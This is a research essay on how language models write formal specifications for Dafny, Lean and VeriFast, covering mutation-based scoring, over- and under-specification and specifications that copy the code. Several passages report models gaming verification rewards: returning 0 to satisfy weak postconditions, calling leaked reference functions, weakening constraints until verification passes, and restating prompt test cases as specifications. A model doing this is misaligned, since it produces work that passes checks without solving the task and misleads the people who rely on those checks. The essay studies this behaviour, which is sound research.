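The Diem code had only 404 places to mutate, so FAST could try them all. FAST also tested s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS security protocol, which had 6,772. For s2n it used a method from fuzzing, which tests software with many semi-random inputs. FAST favours mutants that produce fewer verification errors than the mutant they came from, or new kinds of error, and mutates those again. In one case, a mutant that changed an "or" operation to "and" failed verification, but changing the operation again, to "exclusive or", produced a mutant that passed both the verifier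 and the tests.

In Diem, 16 mutants survived verification. In s2n, 348 survived in 72 hours, and Ji and Xu examined 22 of them. Their manual analysis gives a rare direct view of what survivors are in production code:

| Survivors examined | Real gap | Intended gap | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a test (23) | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests (15) | 11 | 3 | 1 |

One of the real gaps was serious. In Diem, every transaction must increase an account's sequence number by 1, or an attacker could replay old transactions. FAST changed the 1 to 0, and the mutant still verified. A unit test caught the mutant, and the team added the missing clause to the specification.

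Another case is closer to specifying an accident. FAST changed the exchange rate that Diem records for a coin, and the mutant passed both the verifier and the tests. The system no longer used the rate, for historical reasons, although it looked important because a stable value was a core requirement. The team still wrote its value into the specification. This may be sensible protection against later changes, but it shows that people can also respond to a surviving mutant by specifying something that currently has no effect.

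The mutant behind the intended gap in s2n is a clear example of an acceptable variant. It set an extra flag when recording a connection's type, and the specification explicitly allows that flag to be on or off. A score that counted this mutant would reward a specification for removing a choice that its writers deliberately left open.

Failing tests are good evidence, at least in these two projects, but passing tests are less reliable. Every test of `FindMax` on an array with at least two elements runs the comparison that the `>=` mutant alters, but only a test with a tie can expose the change. If no test includes a tie, FAST would classify the gap as intended. That would be correct for a user who wants only the highest price, but not for the auction.

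### Searching for an input that separates two programs

DafnyCert, the tool by Silva and colleagues, replaces the test suite with a search. If it can't prove that a specification is strong, it looks for evidence of weakness:

1. It generates up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition, and runs the original method on them.
2. It creates mutants with an extended version of MutDafny and keeps those that verify against the unchanged specification.
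3. It runs each of these mutants on the same inputs and compares the outputs.
4. If an output differs, it saves the mutant and the input as a certificate that Dafny can check again.

One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, and the resulting mutant verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0. No user would accept that answer. However, VeriEquivBench, the benchmark that contains the method, labels the specification strong.

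Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 methods. It certified 3,055 specifications as weak and 515 as strong. They completed the certificates for the other 340 with a language-model agent, except for four they did by hand. In total, 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong.

Equivalent mutants can lower the plain mutation score, but the search does not count them as weaknesses, since they never produce a different output. When the search found no certificate, DafnyCert used the score instead and labeled a specification strong only if it killed every mutant. Of the 72 strong specifications in this group, 61 had surviving mutants and so were mislabeled. All of those survivors must have been equivalent on valid inputs, since a strong specification allows only one output for each valid input.

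A cutoff of 83% would have classified this group much better, but Silva and colleagues found that figure using the correct labels. The best cutoff for another set of programs would depend on how many equivalent mutants the tools produce for it.

### Defect or permitted freedom?

A separating input proves that the specification allows two different outputs, but both may be correct, so even the intended specification of `FindMax` counts as weak. Silva and colleagues call their labels intrinsic because they depend only on the specification, and the benchmarks' labels extrinsic because they depend on the task.

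In VeriEquivBench, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong in single-method files turned out to be weak. The number of mistaken labels depends on how many of the tasks have a single right answer, as with the human approvals in Dafny-Synthesis, and Silva and colleagues did not report checking that. They did review ten specifications that the benchmark had labelled weak and DafnyCert had labelled strong, and found that all ten matched their tasks.

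Most of the weaknesses found in VeriEquivBench are probably real defects, though the evidence is indirect. In a sample of 491 methods from the benchmark, the full set of mutation operators found separating inputs for 404. A single operator, which replaces the whole method body with default outputs such as 0 or an empty list, was enough for 73% of those 404. There are probably few tasks where a constant default answer would be acceptable on every input.

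The two operators that change the order of a collection are more suspect, since many tasks don't require a particular order. They belong to the reduced set of 12 that DafnyCert normally uses, but they contribute little on VeriEquivBench. Together, the nine operators that Silva and colleagues added were needed for only 10 of the 404 methods, and two operators, neither of which targets order, covered 90%. A training system could therefore leave out the order operators and still catch most of the grossly weak specifications.

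Leaving out every mutant that seems optional would be a mistake, though. Silva and colleagues mention IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose code processed each request exactly once although its specification didn't require that. Other researchers removed the code that discards duplicate requests, and the system still verified. Someone looking only at the code and the specification couldn't tell whether handling each request once matters more than returning the first index in a tie, because the program does both and the specification mentions neither. But processing a payment twice is much worse than choosing the other of two equal elements.

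### Other ways round the problem

The methods for dealing with equivalent mutants treat the other two kinds differently:

| Method | Equivalent mutants | Acceptable variants | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise them with simple rules | removes about 29% | keeps them | keeps them |
| Search for a separating input | removes all | keeps those it can separate | loses some when the search fails |
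| Alter outputs instead of code | none arise | keeps them | checks them only on chosen inputs |
| Discard mutants that pass the tests | removes all | removes those the tests accept | loses those the tests miss |

(The 29% is for Java.)

For deterministic programs, altering outputs is the simplest way to deal with equivalent mutants. But it doesn't address acceptable variants, which become a larger share of the remaining mutants when only the equivalent ones are removed. In the `FindMax` example, removing the equivalent mutant raises their share from two of five to two of four.

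Discarding mutants that pass the tests is the only method in the table that can remove acceptable variants on purpose. Endres and colleagues used tests this way to select faulty programs. But this filter would have missed about a third of the real gaps that Ji and Xu confirmed, since 11 of the 34 came from mutants that passed every test. The proportion among all survivors in s2n may be higher, because Ji and Xu prioritized mutants that failed tests. The faults the filter misses are also those for which a specification is most useful, since the tests don't catch them.

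As with the checkpoint assertions, the filter's effect on acceptable variants depends on how the tests check an answer. A test that runs `FindMax` on `[7, 7]` and expects exactly 0 rejects the `>=` mutant, so the mutant stays in the pool and a specification can raise its score by fixing the tie-break. A test that accepts any index holding a 7 lets the mutant pass, and the filter discards it if no other test rejects it.

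## Do language models write specifications that are too strict?

A user of `FindMax` who wants any largest element would accept index 0 or index 1 for `[7, 7]`, so a specification that allows only one of them is too strict. The reference implementation returns 0, so any check against the code shows that a specification requiring 1 is false. A specification requiring 0 turns an accident of the program into a rule, but it passes the same checks, and its completeness score goes up because it rejects 1.

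Much of the published data on overly strict specifications covers only requirements that the reference implementation itself violates. To find out how often models specify a program's accidents, researchers need to check whether the specification rejects a correct answer that differs from the reference implementation's.

### Requirements that the code violates

Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, had five language models write postconditions for 420 methods, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source projects. They call a set of postconditions correct if the original method never violates it while running the developers' tests, and complete if it also rejects every mutant of the method. A method has about 24 mutants on average, each of which fails at least one of those tests.

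| Model, one attempt | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% |

Claude's specifications were correct more often than GPT-5's but complete less often. Extra attempts helped GPT-5, but even with five tries it produced at least one complete set for only 44.6% of the methods, compared with at least one correct set for 80.2%.

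Zhang and Zhai then sampled 50 incorrect sets from the two strongest models and labelled one failing postcondition in each. In 27 cases, the model had misused the specification language. Another 17 were cases of "semantic overreach", where the model required something that neither the code nor the documentation supports. For example, one method is documented as removing repeated and trailing underscores from a string, but Claude's postcondition also forbade leading underscores. Another method reads a number of a given length in bits, and according to its comment, it doesn't handle signed values. Claude took this to mean that the result is never negative, but some valid results are negative.

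The 34% is not a rate of overspecification, because all 17 postconditions entered the sample by being false of the reference implementation. A reward like SpecRL's already discourages such mistakes, since a false specification can't be verified. If a postcondition had required ties to be broken the way the code breaks them, Zhang and Zhai's tests would have counted it as correct. Zhang and Zhai did not look for accidents of this kind among the correct sets.

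In 39 of 50 examined cases (78%) where a correct set of postconditions failed to reject a mutant, the postconditions constrained the return value too weakly. For a function that computes the distance between two vectors, Claude required the result to be a non-negative floating-point number that is zero exactly when the vectors are equal, but did not require it to be the distance. A mutant that started the sum at one instead of zero was therefore not rejected, although it is plainly faulty and no user would accept it.

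In this benchmark, a specification is complete only if it rejects every mutant, so a single acceptable variant among the mutants makes the intended specification incomplete. Requiring each mutant to fail a test removes many such variants, but some tests are too strict. For example, the function `k_closest` returns the k points nearest to a given point. One mutant returned equally good results in a different order and failed a test that expected one particular list. Zhang and Zhai removed this mutant and another like it because they wanted only faulty mutants.

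They might easily have missed both `k_closest` mutants because of how they wrote the benchmark's model answers. They gave GPT-5-mini each method with its mutants and asked for postconditions that held for the original and failed for the mutants. For 276 of the 420 methods, the draft killed every mutant and became the model answer. For the other 144, two experts revised the postconditions until they killed every mutant except 45, which the experts judged unsuitable and dropped. Those 45 included both `k_closest` mutants. If GPT-5-mini's draft had specified the exact order of the points, it would have killed both, and the experts would have had no reason to look at them. Two is therefore a minimum count of acceptable variants, and the 276 methods whose first drafts succeeded may contain more.

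This procedure favours exact specifications as model answers. It doesn't directly affect the scores in the table, which depend only on the tests and the mutants. It would matter more if someone trained a language model to imitate those answers.

The experiment also compared the specifications that models write from comments and from code. GPT-5 wrote complete specifications in 17.7% of attempts when it saw only the natural-language comments, 29.0% when it saw only the code, and 29.8% when it saw both. Some of the gain from seeing the code could come from accidents that the comments don't mention, but most of it probably comes from ordinary behaviour that a short comment leaves out, because the missing constraints were usually basic.

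### Testing against other correct answers

Agarwal and colleagues came closer to testing for overspecification. Their benchmark has 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A model writes a specification from each problem statement alone, and they test the specification on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. A good specification accepts the valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects the rest.

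Some of the outputs come from "hacks", a Codeforces feature that lets one contestant propose an input meant to break another's program. The site runs the program on that input and checks its output. Agarwal and colleagues require a specification to accept the outputs judged right and reject those judged wrong. When a problem has several right answers, an output judged right may differ from the official solution's, and a specification that accepts only the official answer would then fail.

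| Model | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Problems with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.2% | 89.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.8% | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% | 65.5% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications failed to accept 12% of correct outputs, but 54 of the 581, or 9%, did not compile, and a specification that doesn't compile fails tests of every kind. If these account for about 9 points of the shortfall on both correct and wrong outputs, the rest caused about 3 points of the shortfall on correct outputs and 14 points on wrong ones. So its usable specifications let through wrong outputs several times as often as they rejected correct ones.

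Strictness looks more common when we count specifications instead of test cases. Of the 191 faulty specifications from GPT-5.3-Codex that compiled, about 82 rejected at least one valid input or correct output. The other 109 or so failed only by accepting invalid inputs or wrong outputs. The published figures don't show how many of the 82 rejected valid inputs and how many rejected correct outputs.

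Even when a specification rejects a correct output, that usually isn't evidence that it specifies an accident. For 489 of the 581 problems, each input has only one correct output, so a specification that rejects it is wrong about the answer. Problem 2074D, for example, asks how many points with whole-number coordinates lie inside at least one of several circles centred on the horizontal axis. Gemini's postcondition built horizontal intervals, sorted them, merged the overlaps and added up the lengths, but there was an error somewhere in this calculation. It rejected 13, the correct answer for a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and one of radius 1 centred at 1. Claude Opus 4.6's simpler postcondition, which counts the covered points column by column, passed every test.

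Agarwal and colleagues call Gemini's mistake over-specification, which is fair in that the postcondition rules out a correct answer. But a correct program would also violate the postcondition, so the mistake is closer to Zhang and Zhai's semantic overreach than to a tie-break in `FindMax`.

Only the remaining 92 problems could show a model preferring one right answer to another, and Agarwal and colleagues don't report a separate rejection rate for them. Their detailed examples include three problems that accept any of several answers, and the models' specifications for these were mostly too loose. One problem asks for the whole numbers in a range to be paired so that no pair has a common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, so it accepted 3 with 6. Another asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible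 ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex defined a function for comparing the ratios but never used it, so its specification accepted any rectangle the sticks could form.

This is mildly reassuring about models that work from a task description, but these models never saw a solution, so they had no accidents to copy. In SpecRL the model sees the code and no description, so one would expect the most copying there.

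### A search that had to return the first match

The clearest example of a model specifying an accident comes from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. The researchers removed the specifications, loop invariants and other verifier hints from 110 Dafny programs, leaving the code, a comment describing the task, and some tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then wrote the missing parts, with up to nine rounds of repair.

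 One program, `LinearSearch`, has a comment that asks for an index where a value x occurs, or -1 if there is none. The code scans from the left, so it returns the first match. In one attempt, Claude wrote a correct specification and then added

```
ensures index >= 0 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < index ==> a[k] != x
```

This clause requires the first match, which the comment doesn't specify. It verifies because it is true of the code, but it doesn't help a caller that can use any match.

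The ordinary tests didn't catch the clause. One of them searches for 3 in `[3, 2, 1, 3]` and asserts that the result is 0 or 3, which Dafny can prove with or without the clause. The researchers therefore added assertions that Dafny should fail to prove, for example that the result is 0. If Dafny proves one of these, the specification requires more than the task does.

The researchers compared the final specifications with ones that experts had written, and 106 of the 110 were logically equivalent. One had a postcondition that was too strong, and three had preconditions that were too weak. The weak preconditions are also close to overspecification. In one, the task requires a non-empty array, but the model left that requirement out because the code handles an empty array safely. A new implementation then has to handle empty arrays too, although the user never asked for that. In all four cases,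 the specification followed the code where it went beyond the description. Claude corrected all four after seeing which assertions Dafny had wrongly proved.

A rate of 4 in 110 is low, but it is poor evidence of whether specifications are more often too strict or too weak. The researchers compared only one specification per program, and for 108 of the programs that specification had already passed tests designed to expose weak postconditions. They had also shortened each specification by deleting whatever Dafny did not need. This could easily have removed tie-break clauses that no test needed, so the original answers may have contained more of them. Many of the 110 tasks also have only one right answer, so they have no tie to break and should not count in the denominator for this question.

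### Stronger or weaker than what the user wrote

VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages that is good at reasoning about memory. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave three models 303 C functions, each with its intended behaviour written in three ways. They had people compare the resulting preconditions and postconditions with the input, and counted changes in both directions.

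| How the input described the behaviour | Equivalent | Strengthened | Weakened | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Formal specification | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Formal specification with details needed for the proof | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |

When given natural language, the models strengthened the behaviour in 11% of cases and weakened it in 13%, but they almost never weakened a formal specification. Over all three kinds of input, Gemini 2.5 Pro strengthened 72 specifications and weakened 17, while GPT-4o strengthened 44 and weakened 56.

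These numbers are the best evidence here that models write specifications that are too strong about as often as ones that are too weak. But "strengthened" means stronger than the description, and a stronger specification may still accept every correct program. Suppose a function appends a value to a list, but its comment describes the result only as a list without cycles. A specification that also requires the new value to be at the end is stronger, and the user would probably welcome it. Fan and colleagues count strengthened specifications as preserving the intended behaviour.

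The labels are also uncertain. The people who assigned them reached only fair agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, and disagreed on more than 275 of the outputs written from natural language before settling on a label. Only 31.4% of all outputs verified, so some of the strengthened specifications may not hold for the code. To find accidents among the 146 strengthened specifications, someone would have to write a second correct version of each function and check whether the specification allows it.

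### Why weakness looks more common

Other studies found many specifications that were too weak, some of them empty. *Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SpecRL's, examined SpecGen, a tool that has a language model write Java specifications and revise them using the verifier's error messages. The study ran SpecGen with GPT-3.5-turbo on programs with 173 human-written pairs of preconditions and postconditions. SpecGen produced 107 pairs that verified. Of these, 37 were weaker than the human version and another 29 were stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

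In one case, the postcondition required an integer result to lie between the smallest and largest possible integers, which every integer does. On two other sets of programs, 25% to 33% of GPT-3.5-turbo's verified specifications had no postcondition or only `ensures true`. With the newer DeepSeek-R1, the share was still 13% to 19%. Huang and colleagues suggest that models weaken or drop constraints on difficult programs until the verifier accepts what is left. The Re:Form models did the same when they were rewarded only for passing verification.

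The comparison with human postconditions can't reveal overspecification, because it treats any stronger postcondition as an improvement. The proposed remedy, Path2Spec, could even cause overspecification. It has a model list every path through the code, with the condition for taking it and the output it produces, and then write a specification for each path. This prevents empty specifications, but one path through `FindMax` returns -1 for an empty array, and a faithful description of that path would include the -1.

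Weak specifications also cause problems when a model is trained to write programs that satisfy them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fill in missing Dafny code, rewarding it mainly when the result verified. The average reward on unseen problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then examined the programs that the training run had logged for five problems and found what the thesis calls specification hacking.

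One problem was about packing cowbells into boxes, but its postcondition required only a result of at least 0, so the model wrote a program that returned 0. Another was to compute the remaining area of a farm, but its specification included a function that computed the answer, so the model's program just called that function. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier correctly accepted them. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider collection of 2,334 tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of them.

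The specifications came with the problems, so Tan's results don't show how often the trained model would write weak ones itself. They do show why a weak specification is easier to notice than one that is too strict. When a model returns 0 for every packing problem, anyone who reads its code can see that something is wrong. If the specification had instead demanded one particular packing out of several good ones, the model would have had to produce that packing or fail. The training curve would have looked like that of a harder problem, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to look further.

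Language models probably still write specifications that are too weak more often than ones that are too strict. Weakness was the main fault where researchers examined individual mistakes, and even after SpecRL's training, the 7B model scored only 24.30% on completeness for contest programs. A specification that rejects so few altered outputs is mostly missing requirements, though it can still require some of the program's accidental behavior.

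### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a model on a mutation score and then measured how often its specifications reject other correct answers. SpecRL did the training but not the measurement. Neither part of the experiment looks especially difficult.

One part is to estimate *a*, the share of acceptable variants, in an existing set of spectests. Reviewers could draw 1,000 programs at random from SpecRL's main collection, take one spectest from each, and decide whether the altered output is wrong, acceptable, or an answer to an input the task excludes. If 5% were acceptable, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

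The reviewers would need task descriptions to judge whether a tie matters. If a program has no description, they should be able to answer "unclear". A language model could help with the first pass, but people should check its work. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be faulty.

The other part is to compare models before and after training. One test uses pairs of correct programs that differ only in an accidental detail. For `FindMax`, the pair would be the original program, which returns the first index of the maximum, and the `>=` mutant, which returns the last. The model writes a specification for each program separately. If each specification requires the index its own program returns, the model is copying the code. If both specifications allow both programs, it has left the choice open. Someone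 has to check that both programs solve the task, but doesn't have to judge each specification the model writes.

The pairs should cover ties, the order of collections and the values returned on bad input, since a model may treat each of these differently. The 92 Codeforces problems with several right answers would be a good source, although someone would have to translate the solutions into Dafny.

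A rise in copying after training would not by itself show that the acceptable variants caused it, because a model rewarded for strength may become stricter in general. A third version of the model, trained on the same spectests with the acceptable variants removed, would help to separate the two explanations:

| Reward used in training | Copying if acceptable variants are the cause | Copying if all pressure for strength is the cause |
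|---|---|---|
| Verification only | low | low |
| Verification and all spectests | high | high |
| Verification and only the spectests with wrong outputs | low | high |

The comparison should include only specifications that verify, and it should also report how many wrong outputs they reject. Otherwise a model could appear to copy fewer accidents just because its specifications had become vaguer. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of specifications that copy an accident, the comparison would need about 435 verified specifications from each model. If one answer in ten verifies, as on SpecRL's contest programs, that means sampling about 4,350 answers per model, far fewer than SpecRL generates during training.

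## When does a specification become a second copy of the program?

The exact specification of `FindMax` allows only the output the program produces, but it doesn't describe how the program finds it. For a non-empty array, it says that no element is larger than `a[i]` and that every element before index i is strictly smaller. A model can get the same score without working out either fact. It can rewrite the loop as a function

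```
function Scan(s: seq<int>, i: int, k: int): int
  requires 0 <= i < k <= |s|
  ensures  0 <= Scan(s, i, k) < |s|
  decreases |s| - k
{
  if k == |s| then i
  else if s[k] > s[i] then Scan(s, k, k + 1)
  else Scan(s, i, k + 1)
}
```

and require the method to return whatever that function returns:

```
ensures  a.Length == 0 ==> i == -1
ensures  a.Length > 0 ==> i == Scan(a[..], 0, 1)
```

`Scan` takes the loop's two variables as arguments and calls itself once for each pass through the loop. (The three lines under its name let Dafny verify that it stays inside the array and terminates.) On `[3, 5, 2, 5]`, it starts with i = 0 and k = 1, sets i to 1 because 5 is larger than 3, finds nothing larger after that, and returns 1.

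This specification kills every mutant that changes an output, even if the user wouldn't mind the change. If the training system lets the model define helper functions, the specification would earn the full reward of 1.00 on the ten altered outputs used earlier, compared with 0.80 for the intended specification.

The proof is also short. Apart from the bounds on i and k, the loop needs one invariant:

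```
invariant Scan(a[..], i, k) == Scan(a[..], 0, 1)
```

Under this invariant, continuing from the loop's current position gives the same answer as starting from the beginning. Each pass preserves the invariant because `Scan` does exactly what the loop does, and after the last pass `Scan` returns i. Someone could write this invariant without knowing that the loop looks for a maximum. The same method works for nearly any loop, including one with a bug.

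Copying the program into the specification removes much of the proof effort that would otherwise make a model less likely to specify accidents, such as which of several equally short routes the program returns.

A copying specification makes callers harder to verify. In the auction example, the proof of `HighestPrice` must show that no bid exceeds the price it returns. This follows almost immediately from the intended specification of `FindMax`. The copying specification guarantees only that the index equals `Scan(bids[..], 0, 1)`, so someone also has to prove by induction that `Scan` finds a maximum. This extra work should discourage copying in programs with several methods. But a model can also copy at the next level by requiring `HighestPrice` to return `bids[Scan(bids[..], 0, 1)]`, which is easy to prove from the copying specification of `FindMax`.

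### Exact, algorithmic and long

A specification that determines the output exactly, or is long, is easy to mistake for a copy of the code. The line counts below include helper functions, and `FindMax` itself has 10 lines.

| Specification | Allows only one output? | Contains an algorithm? | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| `FindMax`, intended | no | no | 3 |
| `FindMax`, exact | yes | no | 4 |
| `FindMax`, copying | yes | yes | 11 |
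| `FindMax`, any index whose element equals `a[Scan(a[..], 0, 1)]` | no | yes | 12 |
| Integer sorting: in order, with the same elements as the input | yes | no | 2 |

The 12-line specification runs the whole loop to find the largest value, but accepts any index that holds it. It is logically equivalent to the intended specification, so a specification can contain an algorithm without being overspecified. The four-line exact specification contains no algorithm, but it is overspecified because it requires a particular index when there is a tie.

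Sorting has a short exact specification that leaves the method open, so insertion sort and merge sort both satisfy it. The newsletter post *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* explains that, in general, a specification corresponds to a set of possible implementations, and code is one member of that set.

Even the copying specification of `FindMax` allows other implementations. A new version could scan from the right and update its answer with `>=`, which also returns the first index of the maximum. Proving this version correct takes only ordinary invariants about the elements seen so far under the four-line specification, but the copying specification requires a proof that a scan from the right always agrees with `Scan`, which works from the left. Both specifications allow exactly the same programs, but the copying one makes the original harder to replace.

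Some tasks have no specification much shorter than the code. In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 161 of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval collection, with specifications written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. One problem they left out was MD5, which turns data into a short fingerprint through a fixed series of scrambling steps. They note that its specification would have to describe the exact computation. That would not be overspecification, because people who use MD5 need the same fingerprint that every other MD5 program produces.

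MD5 is unusual, at least among exercises. In Verina, Ye and colleagues report a median length of 4 lines for specifications and 9 for code. The longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program has 38, though they may belong to different problems. So a specification as long as its program is worth checking, but length is only a rough guide, because a whole algorithm can fit on one line if it uses library functions.

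A post on the blog Haskell for all argues, more pessimistically, that a specification precise enough to generate a working program reliably must become code or something close to it. The post is about documents that people write in ordinary language for coding agents, some with long stretches of pseudocode. Its argument fits MD5 well but not sorting, where two clauses are completely precise without describing how to sort.

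### An older argument about specifications that run

People disagreed about whether specifications should contain algorithms long before language models wrote specifications. Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against limiting specification languages to what a computer can execute. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, summarised their arguments and replied to them.

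According to that summary, Hayes and Jones thought a specification should state the properties a system must have, without the algorithmic detail needed to run it. An executable specification may produce one particular result where a more implicit one would allow several. Programmers may also be tempted to copy the executable specification's structure even when another would be better, and a program with a different structure is harder to verify against it. `Scan` has all these faults: it returns 0 for `[7, 7]` when 1 would do, and it makes the scan from the right hard to verify. Hayes and Jones accepted that running a specification on test cases can reveal misunderstandings early, but thought this much less powerful than proving general properties.

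Fuchs thought incorrect software was a more serious problem than limited specification languages. Users who can run a specification can find out that it isn't what they wanted before anyone has written the real program. Fuchs also took example specifications from Hayes and Jones and made them executable without adding new algorithms. For sorting, the computer generates rearrangements of the input until it finds one that is in order. For the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it looks for a common divisor with no larger one. The only addition is an upper limit so that the search ends, which works because no divisor of a number is larger than the number.

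Trying every arrangement is extremely slow, since ten different numbers have more than 3.6 million arrangements, but the specification still describes the answer. The same approach works for `FindMax`. A computer can try every index of `[3, 5, 2, 5]` and keep those with no larger element elsewhere, which gives 1 and 3. Running a specification therefore doesn't have to limit it to one output, as long as the search reports every answer and not just the first.

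### When the program copies the specification

Benchmarks for verified programming have the reverse problem, called specification leakage. The model has to write a program that meets a given specification, so an algorithm in the specification gives away the solution. In an example from Thakur and colleagues, the task was to return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. The specification expressed this condition in a form Lean could evaluate. GPT-4o copied the expression into its program, and the proof needed only a few routine steps.

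Thakur and colleagues therefore wrote Clever's specifications in a form that Lean can't evaluate directly. The revised palindrome specification has four conditions:

- If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the result is false.
- If the sum is more than w, the result is false.

GPT-4o's program no longer mirrored the specification, and its proof failed. But the last two conditions only restate the first two in reverse, and none requires the result ever to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies all four. In this example, hiding the algorithm weakened an exact specification that was also the most natural way to state the task.

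Hiding the implementation doesn't always work either. Clever's specification of the Fibonacci numbers defines them through a logical relation instead of a function, but Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, observe that the recursive function is easy to read off that relation. They also found leakage to be common in Verina, although Ye and colleagues had tried to write specifications that models couldn't use directly as solutions. One Verina task is to count the numbers below a threshold. The specification uses a library function to compute the count, c, and requires both result − c and c − result to be 0. Both conditions are needed to make result equal c, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. The model's program called the same library function.

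Gloeckle and colleagues left such specifications alone and restricted the programs instead. A program must use loops and changing variables, and it may not call a library function that does the work for it. A language model checks this. With the check in place, GPT-5's success rate on Verina fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. Many of the earlier successes were evidently thin wrappers around library calls, though part of the drop may be only because loops are harder to verify. Gloeckle and colleagues also translated both benchmarks into the loop-based style, so, as *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of Clever, points out, their Clever results are for a different test from the original.

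This remedy suits a benchmark in which people write the specifications, but it would do little to stop a model from copying a program into a specification. `FindMax` is already a loop and `Scan` a recursive function, yet a single mechanical invariant connects them.

Some systems deliberately have the model write the program first. *BRIDGE* (George, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) often uses this order in Lean because current models handle executable code more reliably than specifications. The program then serves as a reference for the specification. The checks include whether a specification accepts correct implementations and rejects wrong ones. If the program is right and the task has only one answer, a specification that copies the program passes both checks. George and colleagues warn that a finished proof may be about a statement that is too close to the implementation, instead of the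 intended task.

### Training a model to describe the answer

AuXSpec, the training system by Wang and colleagues, provides the most detailed data on specifications that contain algorithms. Its models write Lean specifications from a problem description, limits on the input and some test cases. They never see an implementation they could copy, but they can still solve the problem themselves and write the solution into the specification.

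A language model acts as a judge and puts each specification into one of three classes. The examples apply the definitions to `FindMax`:

| Class | What the specification does | For `FindMax` |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | states the problem's own condition on the answer | no element is larger than `a[i]` |
| Enumerative | states the same condition over a list of candidates that it builds itself | list all indices, keep those with no larger element elsewhere, and require i to be in the list |
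| Tautological | computes the answer with an algorithm the problem doesn't prescribe | `i == Scan(a[..], 0, 1)` |

A "tautological" specification here is one that duplicates the work of the implementation. It may be correct, and it isn't empty like `ensures true`. The enumerative class is close to Fuchs's generate-and-test method.

If a specification is enumerative or tautological, the judge must also describe a declarative alternative in at most three sentences. The instructions for producing the training data include a test for equations with the result on the left: cover the right-hand side and ask whether one could still recognise a correct result. `i == Scan(a[..], 0, 1)` fails this test because nothing useful remains once the right-hand side is covered. The test doesn't catch the tie-break in the four-line exact specification, because the tie-break is a condition on the result, not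 an equation. A separate judge looks for correct answers that a specification rejects.

The rewards put tautological specifications near the bottom:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | 0.1 |
| Fails a test | 0.2 |
| Passes the tests but is tautological | 0.1 |
| Enumerative, otherwise acceptable | 0.4 |
| Passes every check | 1.0 |

A tautological specification passes every test but gets a lower reward than one that fails a test, because a higher reward can backfire when no answer in the group passes every check, as noted earlier. Suppose that 10 answers in a group of 16 don't compile, 4 fail a test and 2 are tautological. With a reward of 0.1, the tautological answers are 0.025 below the group's mean of 0.125. With a reward of 0.3, the mean would be 0.15 and they would be 0.15 above it, so training would make them more likely. No answer passed every check in 37% of specification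 groups for the 27B model and 47% for the 9B model, so a reward of 0.3 would have encouraged many tautological specifications.

Over all of training, 7.67% of the 27B model's answers to specification tasks were tautological, as were 8.46% of the 9B model's. Only answers that compiled and passed their tests went to the judge, and among those the shares were about 15% and 21%. So models often put an algorithm into a specification even when they have no program to copy and the reward discourages it.

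As training went on, enumerative specifications fell from 17.0% to 2.8% of the 27B model's otherwise acceptable specifications. As with the slow programs described earlier, their advantage turns negative as better answers become common, here once about 3 answers in 16 pass every check. When asked to revise an enumerative specification, the 27B model produced a fully successful declarative version in 74.1% of attempts, and the 9B model in 54.6%.

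Wang and colleagues retrained the 9B model without judges, giving full reward to any specification that passed the test cases. Tautological specifications rose from 1.9% of its answers on the evaluation problems at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150, because the model had learned to restate the test cases in its prompt as the specification. By the end, 84.7% of its specifications passed the training check, but its success rate on the evaluation problems had dropped from 35.8% at step 100 to 20.0%. On Verina, it succeeded 88.4% of the time with test cases in the prompt and 52.0% without them.

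This is good evidence that a reward based only on tests can lead a model to copy whatever it has been shown, although it comes from a single training run in which all the judges were removed at once. In SpecRL, the model sees the whole program, and its reward includes no judge of this kind. Copying would also be harder to detect, because a copied program gives the expected output on every input. Hidden tests taken from the same program would not expose it, though they would expose a list of memorised test cases.

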